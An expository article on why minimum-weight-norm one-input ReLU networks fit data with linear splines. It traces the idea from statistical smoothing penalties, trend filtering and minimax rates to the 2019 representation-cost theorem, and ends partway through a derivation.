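# Minimum-norm ReLU networks and linear splines: the equivalence and what it says about generalisation

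## Background: fitting points with a ReLU network, and linear splines

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples, which leaves many ways to match the examples exactly, and the resulting functions can disagree everywhere else. Much of deep learning theory is about which of these functions training produces, and why that function so often predicts well.

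We have a nearly complete answer for one small case, a network that takes a single number as input, returns a single number, and has one layer of units in between. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for such networks, the functions that fit the data with the smallest weights are essentially those whose slope varies least in total. Joining the data points with straight lines gives one such function.

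### What the network computes

A two-layer ReLU network with one input has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \max(0,\, w_k x + b_k) + c .$$

Each term of the sum is a hidden unit, and the number of units $K$ is the network's width. ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit", the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight $w_k$, adds a bias $b_k$, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight $v_k$. The network then adds up the units and a constant. (Some authors count only the hidden layer, and speak of "one-layer" or "shallow" networks for the same thing.)

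A unit with $w = 2$, $b = -6$ and $v = 1$ outputs $\max(0,\, 2x - 6)$, which is zero for $x$ below 3 and rises with slope 2 above 3. In general, a unit's graph bends where $wx + b = 0$, which is at $x = -b/w$. If $w$ is positive, the slope goes from $0$ on the left of the bend to $vw$ on the right. If $w$ is negative, the slope goes from $vw$ to $0$. In both cases, the slope changes by $v|w|$ from left to right. For example, the mirror-image unit $\max(0,\, 6 - 2x)$, which falls until $x = 3$ and then stays at zero, has the same slope change of $+2$ at the same place. A unit with $w = 0$ only adds a constant.

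A linear spline is a continuous function made of straight pieces, and the points where its slope changes are called knots. Every two-layer ReLU network with one input is a linear spline with at most one knot per hidden unit, because between knots it is a sum of straight lines. There can be fewer knots than units, because the slope changes of units that bend at the same point add up and may cancel. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) uses this to change coordinates, describing each unit by its knot, its contribution to the slope and the side on which it is active, instead of by $(w, b, v)$.

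Conversely, these networks can represent every linear spline with finitely many pieces, and no other functions, as Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*. The usual construction uses one unit per knot. A second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed. In *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026), layers of width proportional to $N$ suffice for $N^2$ knots.

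### Five points and two ways through them

Suppose the data are the five points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 3). The straight lines that connect neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1, 2 and 0. The slope therefore changes by $+1$ at $x = 1$, by $+1$ at $x = 2$ and by $-2$ at $x = 3$. The linear spline that follows these lines, and continues the first and last of them outwards, is the connect-the-dots interpolant. With one unit per knot, a network for it can be read straight off the slope changes:

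$$f(x) = \max(0, x-1) + \max(0, x-2) - 2\max(0, x-3).$$

At $x = 4$, for instance, the three terms are $3$, $2$ and $-2$, which add up to the required 3.

The training error of a network is its average error on the examples it was fitted to, here the average squared difference between $f(x_i)$ and $y_i$. The test error is the same average over fresh examples from the same source. It is the error that matters for prediction, but it can't be computed from the training data alone. An interpolant is a function with zero training error, meaning that it passes exactly through every training point. A network is overparameterised when it has enough hidden units to interpolate the data in infinitely many ways. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) treats the network as overparameterised as soon as its width exceeds the number of data points.

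Five units are already enough to show what this freedom allows. The network

$$g(x) = \max(0, x-1) + \max(0, x-2) + 18\max(0, x-3) - 40\max(0, x-3.5) + 20\max(0, x-4)$$

follows the connect-the-dots interpolant up to $x = 3$, shoots up to a peak halfway to the next data point, and comes back down just in time.

| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 3 |
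| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 3 |

Both functions have zero training error. At $x = 3.5$, $f$ predicts 3 and $g$ predicts 13, so a sixth observation there with value 3 would give $f$ zero error and $g$ a squared error of 100, while a value of 13 would reverse these errors. Changing the spike's height or inverting it would fit any other value exactly. The five points give no reason to prefer one of these functions over another, and Hanin remarks that little can be said about a wide interpolating network between data points without knowing how its weights were chosen.

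The same problem occurs in large networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Ordinary deep networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but had high test error, since there was nothing to learn. On the true labels, the same networks had low training error and low test error, so low training error did not guarantee low test error. The two can also diverge within a single training run. In "grokking", which *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) discusses, a model reaches near-zero training error, predicts badly for many further steps, and then improves sharply on test data while its training error hardly changes.

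Poor interpolants like $g$ can be typical rather than exceptional. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers with many more input dimensions than examples, under two standard models of how the data arise. They draw a classifier uniformly at random from all those that label the training data correctly. All but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same test performance, and over a large range of settings that performance is worse than what is achieved by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. High-dimensional classification is very different from fitting five points on a line, and the typical interpolant does improve when the signal in the data is strong. But good interpolants are rare in their setting, so fitting the data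 cannot by itself explain why training finds one. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) make the general point in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that generalising requires some way of choosing among the infinitely many zero-error networks.

### Small weights

The candidate for "somehow" is the size of the weights. Savarese and colleagues start from a body of theory and experiment which suggests that the number of units does little to limit what networks in practice learn, and that the magnitude of the weights may do the limiting instead. The weight norm makes this precise:

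$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(v_k^2 + w_k^2\right).$$

The norm does not include the biases $b_k$, so changing a bias alone can move a knot along the line without affecting the norm. Drabik and colleagues describe this omission as standard practice, but Boursier and Flammarion (2023) showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that including the biases changes which functions have the smallest norm. It is therefore always necessary to specify which version is meant.

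The weight norm depends on the particular weights, not just on the function they produce. Multiplying a unit's $w$ and $b$ by 10 and dividing its $v$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes the norm. For example, the unit $\max(0, 2x - 6)$ contributes $\tfrac12(1 + 4) = 2.5$ to the norm as written, about 200 after that rescaling, and only 2 if it is rescaled so that $w$ and $v$ are both $\sqrt{2}$. Savarese and colleagues therefore define a function's representation cost as the smallest weight norm with which a network of any width can represent it. No finite network matches a smooth curve exactly, so for these they take the limit over increasingly close approximations. The weight norm can stay bounded in this limit even though the number of units grows without bound.

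The connect-the-dots network above has a norm of 4.5 with the weights as written. Rescaling the third unit so that $w = \sqrt{2}$ and $v = -\sqrt{2}$ reduces the norm to 4. The spiked network $g$ has a norm of 80 when we balance the two weights of every unit in the same way.

The most direct way to get small weights in practice is weight decay, which Boursier and Flammarion credit to Krogh and Hertz (1991). Instead of minimising the training error $L$ alone, this method minimises $L + \lambda C$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), $\lambda = 0.1$ has become a kind of default for the initial training of language models. The optimiser used there, AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step after each gradient update, so the formula describes it only loosely.

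With a fixed $\lambda$, the best network usually trades a little accuracy on the training points for smaller weights. The case of most theoretical interest is an exact fit. A minimum-norm interpolant is a function represented by a network with the smallest weight norm of any interpolating network, whatever its width. Hanin suggests thinking of such functions as the result of an infinitesimal amount of weight decay. He also notes that it is "by no means obvious" that gradient descent reaches one, even with a weight penalty that fades to zero during training.

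### Slope variation and the skip connection

The other quantity in the 2019 result is the function's slope variation, which is defined without reference to weights. It is the total amount by which the slope changes from left to right, with rises and falls both counted as positive. For a linear spline, it is the sum of the absolute slope changes. The connect-the-dots interpolant has slope variation $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$, and $g$ has $1 + 1 + 18 + 40 + 20 = 80$.

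For a smooth function, the slope variation is $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$. Mathematicians use the same notation for splines, although a spline has no ordinary second derivative at its knots. Parhi and Nowak (2023) explain in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* that the second derivative of a ReLU unit is a spike of zero width at the unit's knot, with total mass $v|w|$. If the knots are all distinct, the slope variation of a network is therefore the sum of the $|v_k||w_k|$.

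Slope variation measures how much the slope changes, so it is zero for any straight line, whether the slope is 0 or 1000. A slope that rises from 0 to 2 contributes 2 whether it does so in a single bend, in twenty small ones or along a smooth curve, so the number of knots doesn't matter in itself. Slope variation grows when a function bends one way and then back again, as $g$ does around its spike.

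Straight lines cause a small mismatch here, since they have no slope variation but a network still needs nonzero weights to produce them. Two ReLU units can produce the line $z$, as $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$, but the weights of both are penalised. Many authors therefore add a skip connection, an unpenalised affine term $ax + c$ that goes directly from input to output. Adding $x$ to every output in the example changes the data to (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and (4, 7). The connecting slopes are now 1, 2, 3 and 1, but the slope changes are the same, so the slope variation is still 4. With a skip connection, the old network plus the term $x$ fits the new data without increasing the penalty. Hanin concedes that an unpenalised linear term is not really standard and that he adopts it for cleaner mathematics; Drabik and colleagues observe that transformers, the architecture behind current language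 models, typically do have skip connections. In the original five-point example the slope is zero at both ends, so including a skip connection makes no difference.

### Which linear spline?

The 2019 theorem goes beyond the fact that ReLU networks are linear splines. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) derives that fact in a few lines from the observation that each hidden unit leads to a knot. It holds for every such network, whatever its weights and however they were obtained. The spiked function $g$ and the function $f$ are both linear splines, so knowing only that a network is a linear spline does not constrain its value at $x = 3.5$.

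The theorem concerns the choice among splines. It equates a function's representation cost with its slope variation, apart from a condition on the slopes far to the left and right, which a skip connection removes. In the example, $f$ therefore has a representation cost of 4 and $g$ has one of 80. No function through the five points has a cost below 4, although others besides $f$ also attain it. When Savarese and colleagues write that the minimal-norm fit "is given by a linear spline interpolation", they mean the spline with its knots at the data points, which is a much stronger claim than that the fit is piecewise linear.

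Whether the connect-the-dots interpolant is a good choice depends on the process behind the data. At $x = 3.5$ it predicts 3, which is sensible if that process bends gently and badly wrong if it has a spike there. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to a family of explanations of deep learning, on which networks predict well because training picks out a "simple" interpolant, one with a low norm or a smooth graph. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect a small class of candidate functions to good generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. They conclude that calling a function "simple" brings in an unstated, substantive assumption about the data. The one-input ReLU network is a good test of their objection because the assumption can be stated exactly: among the functions that fit, those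 with the least slope variation are the ones to trust. The question is whether this assumption explains good prediction, and for what kind of data.

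## Before 2019: splines and smoothness penalties in statistics

Statisticians were fitting curves with a penalty on slope variation more than twenty years before anyone connected it with neural networks. Their data came with noise, according to the model

$$y_i = f_0(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $f_0$ is an unknown function, the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $y_i$ are the responses, and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent random errors with mean zero. An interpolant reproduces the errors along with the curve, so it is usually a poor estimate of $f_0$. An analyst who knows that $f_0$ is a straight line can estimate two coefficients and stop there. Nonparametric regression covers the case where nobody knows a formula and the only assumption is that $f_0$ is smooth in some sense. A standard approach is to minimise

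$$\tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \lambda P(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is a penalty that grows as $f$ becomes less smooth. A small $\lambda$ gives a curve that follows the responses closely, and a large one gives a smoother curve that misses more of them. The choice of $P$ determines what "smooth" means.

### Squared and absolute curvature

The penalties $\int (f'')^2$ and $\int |f''|$ on the second derivative look almost alike. The first has a single minimiser, the natural cubic spline. It consists of cubic pieces that meet at the inputs with a continuous slope and second derivative, and it is a straight line beyond the first and last inputs. Statisticians call the fitted curve a cubic smoothing spline. *Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering* (Tibshirani, 2014) describes it as by far the most common kind of smoothing spline in practice.

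The second penalty is the slope variation, and some linear spline always attains its minimum. *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) traces spline solutions for penalties of this type back to the 1970s. One work from that decade is *Spline solutions to L¹ extremal problems in one and several variables* (Jerome and Fisher, 1975), where "L¹" means that a function is measured by the integral of its absolute value.

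To see why the two penalties lead to such different curves, suppose the slope has to change by $s$ and does so evenly over a stretch of width $w$. The second derivative there is $s/w$, so the squared penalty is $(s/w)^2 \cdot w = s^2/w$ and the absolute penalty is $|s|$. Halving the width doubles the squared penalty, and a sharp corner makes it infinite, so the smoothing spline spreads its curvature out. The absolute penalty is the same for a corner as for a gentle bend with the same total change of slope.

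Corners then have an advantage, because rounding them off while still passing through the data often requires extra slope. Take responses 0, 1, 0 at $x = -1, 0, 1$. The connect-the-dots interpolant has slope $1$, then $-1$, and a slope variation of 2. The natural cubic spline through these points has $f''(x) = -3(1-|x|)$ between $-1$ and $1$. Its squared penalty is 6, the smallest possible for an interpolant, but its slope falls from $1.5$ to $-1.5$, which is a slope variation of 3. It has to climb more steeply at the sides to make room for the rounded top. (With other data a smooth curve can tie with the linear spline on slope variation, but it can't beat it.)

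### Where the knots can go

Any knot that a linear spline has between inputs can be moved to the inputs without changing the fit to the data or raising the slope variation. Suppose the slope changes by $s$ at a knot $t$ between neighbouring inputs $a$ and $b$. We can replace this bend with a slope change of $s\,(b-t)/(b-a)$ at $a$ and one of $s\,(t-a)/(b-a)$ at $b$. These add up to $s$, and the function changes only between $a$ and $b$. Bends at or beyond the outermost inputs can be removed without changing the fit. The result is the connect-the-dots interpolant of the fitted values, with at most $n-2$ knots.

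Mammen and van de Geer (1997), in *Locally Adaptive Regression Splines*, use this fact in a wider setting. They penalise the total variation of $f$ or of any of its derivatives, and prove that a spline always attains the minimum. The spline has constant pieces when the penalty is on $f$, linear pieces when it is on $f'$, quadratic pieces when it is on $f''$, and so on. The knots can always lie at inputs if the pieces are constant or linear, but not always if they are quadratic or of higher degree.

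Moving a knot in a quadratic spline changes its values at later inputs. Replacing $\max(0, x-t)^2$ by the matching weighted average of $\max(0,x-a)^2$ and $\max(0,x-b)^2$ leaves an error of $(t-a)(b-t)$ at every input beyond $b$, and further bends have to cancel it. For example, the second derivative of $\max(0, x-\tfrac12)^2$ changes only once, by 2. A quadratic spline that matches this function at the six inputs $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2, 3$ and has knots only at inputs needs changes in its second derivative whose sizes add up to at least 5.

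Mammen and van de Geer show that this matters little for estimation when the inputs are dense enough. Confining the knots to the inputs then raises the penalty by at most a constant factor, changes the curve only slightly, and leaves the rate of convergence unchanged. For slope variation, the case that matters for ReLU networks, the restriction does not raise the penalty.

Fixing the possible knots also turns the problem into a familiar one. Every candidate has the form

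$$f(x) = c + ax + \sum_{j=2}^{n-1} \theta_j \max(0,\, x - x_j),$$

and its slope variation is $\sum_j |\theta_j|$. This is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, which statisticians know as the lasso. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (2007) makes the same reduction for total variation penalties of any order, provided that the knots are fixed in advance. The formula is also that of a two-layer ReLU network with a skip connection, whose knots stay at the data while only the output weights vary; the 2019 result shows that weight decay imposes the same penalty when all the weights can vary.

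### A penalised fit by hand

The three-point example is small enough to solve completely. The responses are again 0, 1, 0 at $x=-1,0,1$, but now the curve may miss them. The only useful place for a knot is $x=0$. The data are symmetric and the best fitted values are unique, so they must have the form $a, b, a$. If $b \ge a$, the slope changes from $b-a$ to $-(b-a)$, and the quantity to minimise is

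$$\tfrac12\left(a^2 + (1-b)^2 + a^2\right) + 2\lambda(b-a).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = \lambda$ and $b = 1-2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the fitted values are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the slope variation drops from 2 to 1.4. This solution holds while $b \ge a$, that is, for $\lambda \le 1/3$. For larger $\lambda$ the fit stays at the constant 1/3, which is the ordinary least-squares line. Debarre and colleagues show that in general there is a finite threshold $\lambda_{\max}$ above which penalised regression is the same as linear regression.

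Mammen and van de Geer give a condition for when a bend improves the fit enough to justify its penalty. Let $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ be the residuals. Adding a small slope change $\delta$ at $t$ improves the fit by approximately $\delta \sum_i r_i \max(0, x_i - t)$ and increases the penalty by at most $\lambda|\delta|$. At the optimum, the size of this sum can't exceed $\lambda$ for any $t$, and it must equal $\lambda$ at every knot. With fitted values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the residuals are $-0.1$, $0.2$ and $-0.1$. The sum has size 0.1 at $t=0$, which is exactly $\lambda$, and only 0.05 at $t = \pm 0.5$, where a small bend would increase the penalty by twice as much as it improved the fit.

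The squared penalty has no such threshold. For three equally spaced points it equals $\tfrac32$ times the square of the slope change between the two connecting lines, and with $\lambda = 1/42$ the smoothing spline gives the same fitted values, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the middle response changes while each $\lambda$ stays fixed, the two methods give different fitted values.

| Responses | Absolute penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Squared penalty, $\lambda = 1/42$ |
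|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.24, 0.03 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 0.1, 9.8, 0.1 | 1, 8, 1 |

The squared penalty shrinks every bend by 30 per cent. The absolute penalty reduces the slope change at the knot by a fixed 0.6, which removes the small bend in the first row and hardly affects the large one in the last. The absolute penalty therefore suits a curve with a few strong bends and a lot of noise elsewhere.

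In the squared column, multiplying the responses by ten multiplies the fitted values by ten, because the fitted values of a smoothing spline are a matrix times the responses, and the matrix depends only on the inputs and $\lambda$. Estimators with this property are called linear, whatever the shape of the curves they produce. Kernel estimators, which average nearby responses with weights that do not depend on the responses, are also linear. The estimator with the absolute penalty is nonlinear, even though its curves are made of straight lines.

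### From locally adaptive splines to trend filtering

Mammen and van de Geer called their estimators locally adaptive because the knot locations depend on the data. A cubic smoothing spline has a knot at every input, whereas with the absolute penalty most inputs are not knots. Mammen and van de Geer conjectured that near a point where $f_0$ curves, neighbouring knots of the linear-spline estimate are about $n^{-1/5}$ apart. Their algorithm starts with a spline through all the responses at $\lambda = 0$, then adds and removes knots as $\lambda$ grows, until it reaches the least-squares polynomial. They tried the linear version on 300 noisy observations of a function made of three straight pieces, with a jump at $x=0.3$ and a corner at $x=0.7$, and reported that the estimate reflected both features well.

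The method was hard to use on large datasets. In the lasso form above, each hinge function is nonzero at about half the inputs on average, so a computer has to store and process a dense table of $n \times n$ numbers. Trend filtering, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2009, avoids this by working with the fitted values $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ directly. For equally spaced inputs, and with the spacing absorbed into $\lambda$, its linear version minimises

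$$\tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \beta_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-2} |\beta_i - 2\beta_{i+1} + \beta_{i+2}| .$$

Each term of the penalty involves only three neighbouring values, which makes the computation much faster. Tibshirani puts the practical limit for trend filtering at around a million points, while locally adaptive splines are too slow to be practical at 10,000. In one cubic example with 10,000 points, 4,000 steps along the path of solutions took less than two and a half minutes with trend filtering and an hour with locally adaptive splines.

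Tibshirani also proved that, for equally spaced inputs and constant or linear pieces, the two methods give identical fitted values at every $\lambda$. This is easy to believe in the linear case, because the second sum is, up to scaling, the slope variation of the spline that connects the fitted values. For quadratic and higher-degree pieces, the trend filtering estimate isn't strictly a spline, because its lower derivatives have tiny breaks, but the two curves look the same in Tibshirani's cubic examples.

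His comparisons with smoothing splines also used cubic pieces, so they tested the absolute penalty in general rather than slope variation specifically. The first used 128 noisy observations of a curve on $[0,1]$ that is smooth up to about $0.8$ and wiggly after that. He gave both methods 19 degrees of freedom, a measure of how many parameters a fit effectively uses. Trend filtering followed both parts of the curve, but the smoothing spline flattened the wiggles. With 30 degrees of freedom, the smoothing spline recovered the wiggles but also followed noise in the smooth part. The second used 1,000 observations of a wave that oscillates faster and faster towards zero. At 50 degrees of freedom, trend filtering captured about four cycles and the smoothing spline three.

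These functions were chosen to show the difference. Tibshirani says that the two methods give similar results when a function is equally smooth, or equally wiggly, throughout. Smoothing splines are also faster. A single fit to the wave took about 0.005 seconds, while trend filtering took about 28 seconds to reach its estimate with 50 degrees of freedom, because its algorithm went through nearly 4,000 steps and produced an estimate at each one.

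### How fast the error can shrink

Simulations can't settle whether the squared penalty is at a real disadvantage or just needs better tuning. For that, statisticians compare worst cases. Fix a class $\mathcal F$ of possible functions $f_0$. For any estimator $\hat f$, find the function in the class on which its expected squared error, averaged over the inputs, is largest. Then choose the estimator for which this largest error is smallest:

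$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \min_{\hat f}\, \max_{f_0 \in \mathcal F}\; \mathbb E\left[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat f(x_i) - f_0(x_i)\big)^2\right].$$

The minimax rate is the speed at which $R_n(\mathcal F)$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Restricting the minimum to linear estimators gives the linear minimax rate, which can be slower.

For functions on $[0,1]$ whose slope variation stays below a fixed bound, the minimax rate for the mean squared error is $n^{-4/5}$. Mammen and van de Geer prove that their estimator achieves it. Their theorem gives a rate of $n^{-k/(2k+1)}$ for the root mean squared error, and slope variation corresponds to $k=2$, so the mean squared error has rate $n^{-4/5}$. No estimator has a faster minimax rate, because the class contains all functions with a suitably bounded $\int (f'')^2$, for which $n^{-4/5}$ was already known to be the best possible rate.

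The limit on linear estimators comes from Donoho and Johnstone's *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage* (1998). They study Besov classes, which have a parameter $\sigma$ for how smooth the functions are and a parameter $p$ for how unevenly their roughness may be spread. For $p = 1$, the most uneven case they treat, the exponents are $2\sigma/(2\sigma+1)$ for all estimators and $(2\sigma-1)/(2\sigma)$ for linear ones. The class of functions whose slope has bounded variation lies between two such classes with $\sigma = 2$, so its exponents are $4/5$ and $3/4$. Tibshirani's formulas for penalties of any order give the same exponents.

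| Bounded quantity | Best rate, any estimator | Best rate, linear estimators |
|---|---|---|
| $\int (f'')^2$ | $n^{-4/5}$ | $n^{-4/5}$ |
| slope variation, $\int \lvert f''\rvert$ | $n^{-4/5}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |
| total variation of $f$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

Smoothing splines suit the functions in the first row, and *Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines* (2020) confirms that they and several other linear methods are optimal on classes of this kind. The second row allows functions with corners. The bound there applies to every linear method, so better tuning of $\lambda$ can't overcome it.

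A function with one corner shows where the $3/4$ comes from. Let $f_0$ be flat up to some unknown point and rise with slope 1 after it, and estimate it with a kernel estimator that averages the responses within a distance $h$. Each average uses a number of responses proportional to $nh$, so noise contributes an error of order $1/(nh)$ everywhere. On the straight parts, averaging introduces no other error. Within a distance $h$ of the corner, it rounds the corner off and misses by an amount of order $h$. That is a squared error of order $h^2$ on a fraction of the interval of order $h$, or $h^3$ on average. The total,

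$$h^3 + \frac{1}{nh},$$

is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, and is then of order $n^{-3/4}$. For a function that curves gently everywhere, the first term is $h^4$ instead, and the same calculation gives $n^{-4/5}$.

The corner needs a narrow window, but on the straight parts a wide window would average away more of the noise. A linear estimator's weights can't depend on the responses, so the responses can't be used to choose where to narrow the window. Donoho and Johnstone describe the result as oversmoothing the spiky part, undersmoothing the flat part, or both. The absolute penalty avoids this by placing a knot near the corner and fitting nearly straight lines on either side. Another solution is to use wavelets, which split a function into small local waves. Donoho and Johnstone achieve the optimal rate by discarding the waves whose estimated coefficients are small. Mammen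 and van de Geer add that kernel estimators can achieve it too if the data determine the window separately at each point, which makes the estimators nonlinear.

For slope variation, the gap between the two rates is small. Their ratio is $n^{1/20}$, which is about 2 at a million observations, and constants that the rates leave out could easily matter more. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many observations at the faster rate and 22 times as many at the slower one. The gap is much larger in the last row of the table, where functions may jump and the ratio is $n^{1/6}$, or 10 at a million observations.

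The limit is also relevant to neural networks, because one line of theory approximates very wide networks by kernel methods with a fixed kernel. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, point out that such methods are suboptimal for functions of uneven smoothness, so this theory can't fully explain an advantage of networks over kernels. From 2021 onwards, researchers studied whether networks trained with a penalty reach the faster rate.

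All of these guarantees require a suitable positive $\lambda$. In Mammen and van de Geer's theorem, $\lambda$ grows like $n^{1/5}$ when the penalty is on slope variation and the squared errors are summed over the data. At $\lambda = 0$ the fitted values equal the responses, so the mean squared error at the inputs equals the noise variance, however many observations there are.

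## 2019: the smallest weight norm equals the slope variation

Neural network researchers arrived at the same penalty by asking why very wide networks do not overfit. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on two standard image datasets, without any explicit penalty such as weight decay. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size, even when five per cent of the labels were random. By the classical account it should have risen, because the extra units add freedom without improving the fit. Neyshabur and his co-authors concluded that something other than the number of units must limit what these networks learn, and suggested the size of the weights.

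They also proved a short theorem about what a penalty on the weights does in a two-layer network. Five years later, Savarese and colleagues used it to work out the representation cost $R(f)$ of any function of one input, for networks without a skip connection:

$$R(f) = \max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

Here $f'(-\infty)$ and $f'(+\infty)$ are the slopes that $f$ approaches far to the left and far to the right. Both limits exist whenever the slope variation is finite.

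### Squared weights turn into absolute values

Take a single unit $v\max(0, wx+b)$ and any number $c > 0$. Because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ leaves the unit's output unchanged. Its contribution to the weight norm becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{v^2}{c^2} + c^2w^2\right) \;\ge\; |v||w| .$$

This is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which holds because $(|v|/c - c|w|)^2$ can't be negative. The two sides are equal when the rescaled weights have the same size, $|v|/c = c|w|$. We can rescale each unit separately, so for a given function the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12\sum_k(v_k^2+w_k^2)$ equals that of $\sum_k|v_k||w_k|$.

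Neyshabur and colleagues proved this for networks without biases, and Savarese and colleagues checked that unpenalised biases make no difference. If the biases are penalised, the penalty on a unit also depends on where its knot is. According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version of the result appeared in 1998 but attracted little notice until researchers rediscovered it in the 2010s. Parhi and Nowak also state a version for deep networks, in which the weights going into a ReLU unit and those coming out of it have the same norm at any minimum of the training error plus weight decay.

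A unit changes the slope by $v|w|$. The smallest penalty for a slope change of $\delta$ is therefore $|\delta|$, reached when both weights have size $\sqrt{|\delta|}$. Although weight decay is quadratic in the weights, this smallest penalty is proportional to the absolute slope change, like the lasso penalty behind locally adaptive splines. The penalty is the same whether one unit produces the whole change or two units at the same knot produce half each.

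This depends on training both layers. If we fixed the hidden weights and trained only the output weights, the penalty would stay quadratic in the slope changes, and splitting a bend between two identical units would halve its penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues note that very wide networks of that kind reduce to kernel methods, which are linear estimators.

### Infinitely many units

After rescaling, we can assume that every $w_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each unit is then a multiple of one of two hinges: $\max(0, x-t)$, which is active to the right of its knot $t$, or $\max(0, t-x)$, which is active to the left. The unit adds the absolute value of its output weight to the quantity being minimised.

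A smooth curve needs infinitely many knots, but its weight norm can still be finite. For example, the slope of $(x-1)^2$ rises from 0 to 2 between $x=1$ and $x=2$. A network with $K$ evenly spaced knots can approximate this curve with a slope change of $2/K$ at each knot, so its total weight norm is 2 for any $K$. As $K$ grows, the approximation improves and the individual weights shrink like $\sqrt{2/K}$.

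Savarese and colleagues contrast this with the older theory of neural network approximation, which is about how many units a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Barron's 1993 results also bound the output weights, but they concern sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends. The hidden weights in his construction grow without limit as the approximation improves, so the total norm does too.

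In the limit, the output weights form a density $r(t)$ over the right-active hinges and another, $l(t)$, over the left-active ones:

$$f(x) = \int r(t)\max(0,x-t)\,dt + \int l(t)\max(0,t-x)\,dt + c .$$

The weight norm is $\int(|r(t)|+|l(t)|)\,dt$. The densities $r$ and $l$ are signed measures, meaning that they can be negative and can include point masses, so a finite network is a special case.

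The original definition of the limit needed a small repair. Savarese and colleagues required networks to stay within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on the whole line, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. But on the whole line, no finite network stays within a fixed distance of a function with slope $\arctan x$. A finite network is straight beyond its last knot, and this function's distance from any straight line grows at least as fast as $\log x$. The formula still gives the function the value $\pi$, because its second derivative is $1/(1+x^2)$.

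Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, require closeness only between $-1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and exact agreement at zero. They also subtract each hinge's value at zero, because the integrals above can otherwise diverge. Neither correction changes the minimum norm for a finite dataset.

### Two derivatives and a leftover line

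The slope of a right-active hinge is 0 before its knot and 1 after it. The slope of a left-active hinge is $-1$ before its knot and 0 after it. Adding them up gives

$$f'(x) = \int_{t<x} r(t)\,dt - \int_{t>x} l(t)\,dt .$$

When $x$ moves past a knot, a right-active hinge switches on or a left-active one switches off, and either change adds the hinge's output weight to the slope. Therefore

$$f''(x) = r(x) + l(x).$$

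Each hinge contributes a point mass at its knot to the second derivative. Savarese and colleagues relate this to Green's functions, a standard tool for differential equations. The function therefore determines the sum $r + l$, but not how it is divided between the two kinds of hinge. Replacing $\max(0,t-x)$ by $\max(0,x-t)$ adds the line $x-t$, so the division affects only the affine part of $f$.

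The slopes at the two ends fix the rest. Far to the left, only the left-active hinges contribute, so $f'(-\infty) = -\int l$. Far to the right, $f'(+\infty)=\int r$. Write $S$ for the slope variation $\int|f''|$ and $E$ for the sum of the end slopes, so that $E = \int (r-l)$. The representation cost is the smallest value of $\int(|r|+|l|)$ subject to

$$r+l = f'' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int (r-l)\,dt = E .$$

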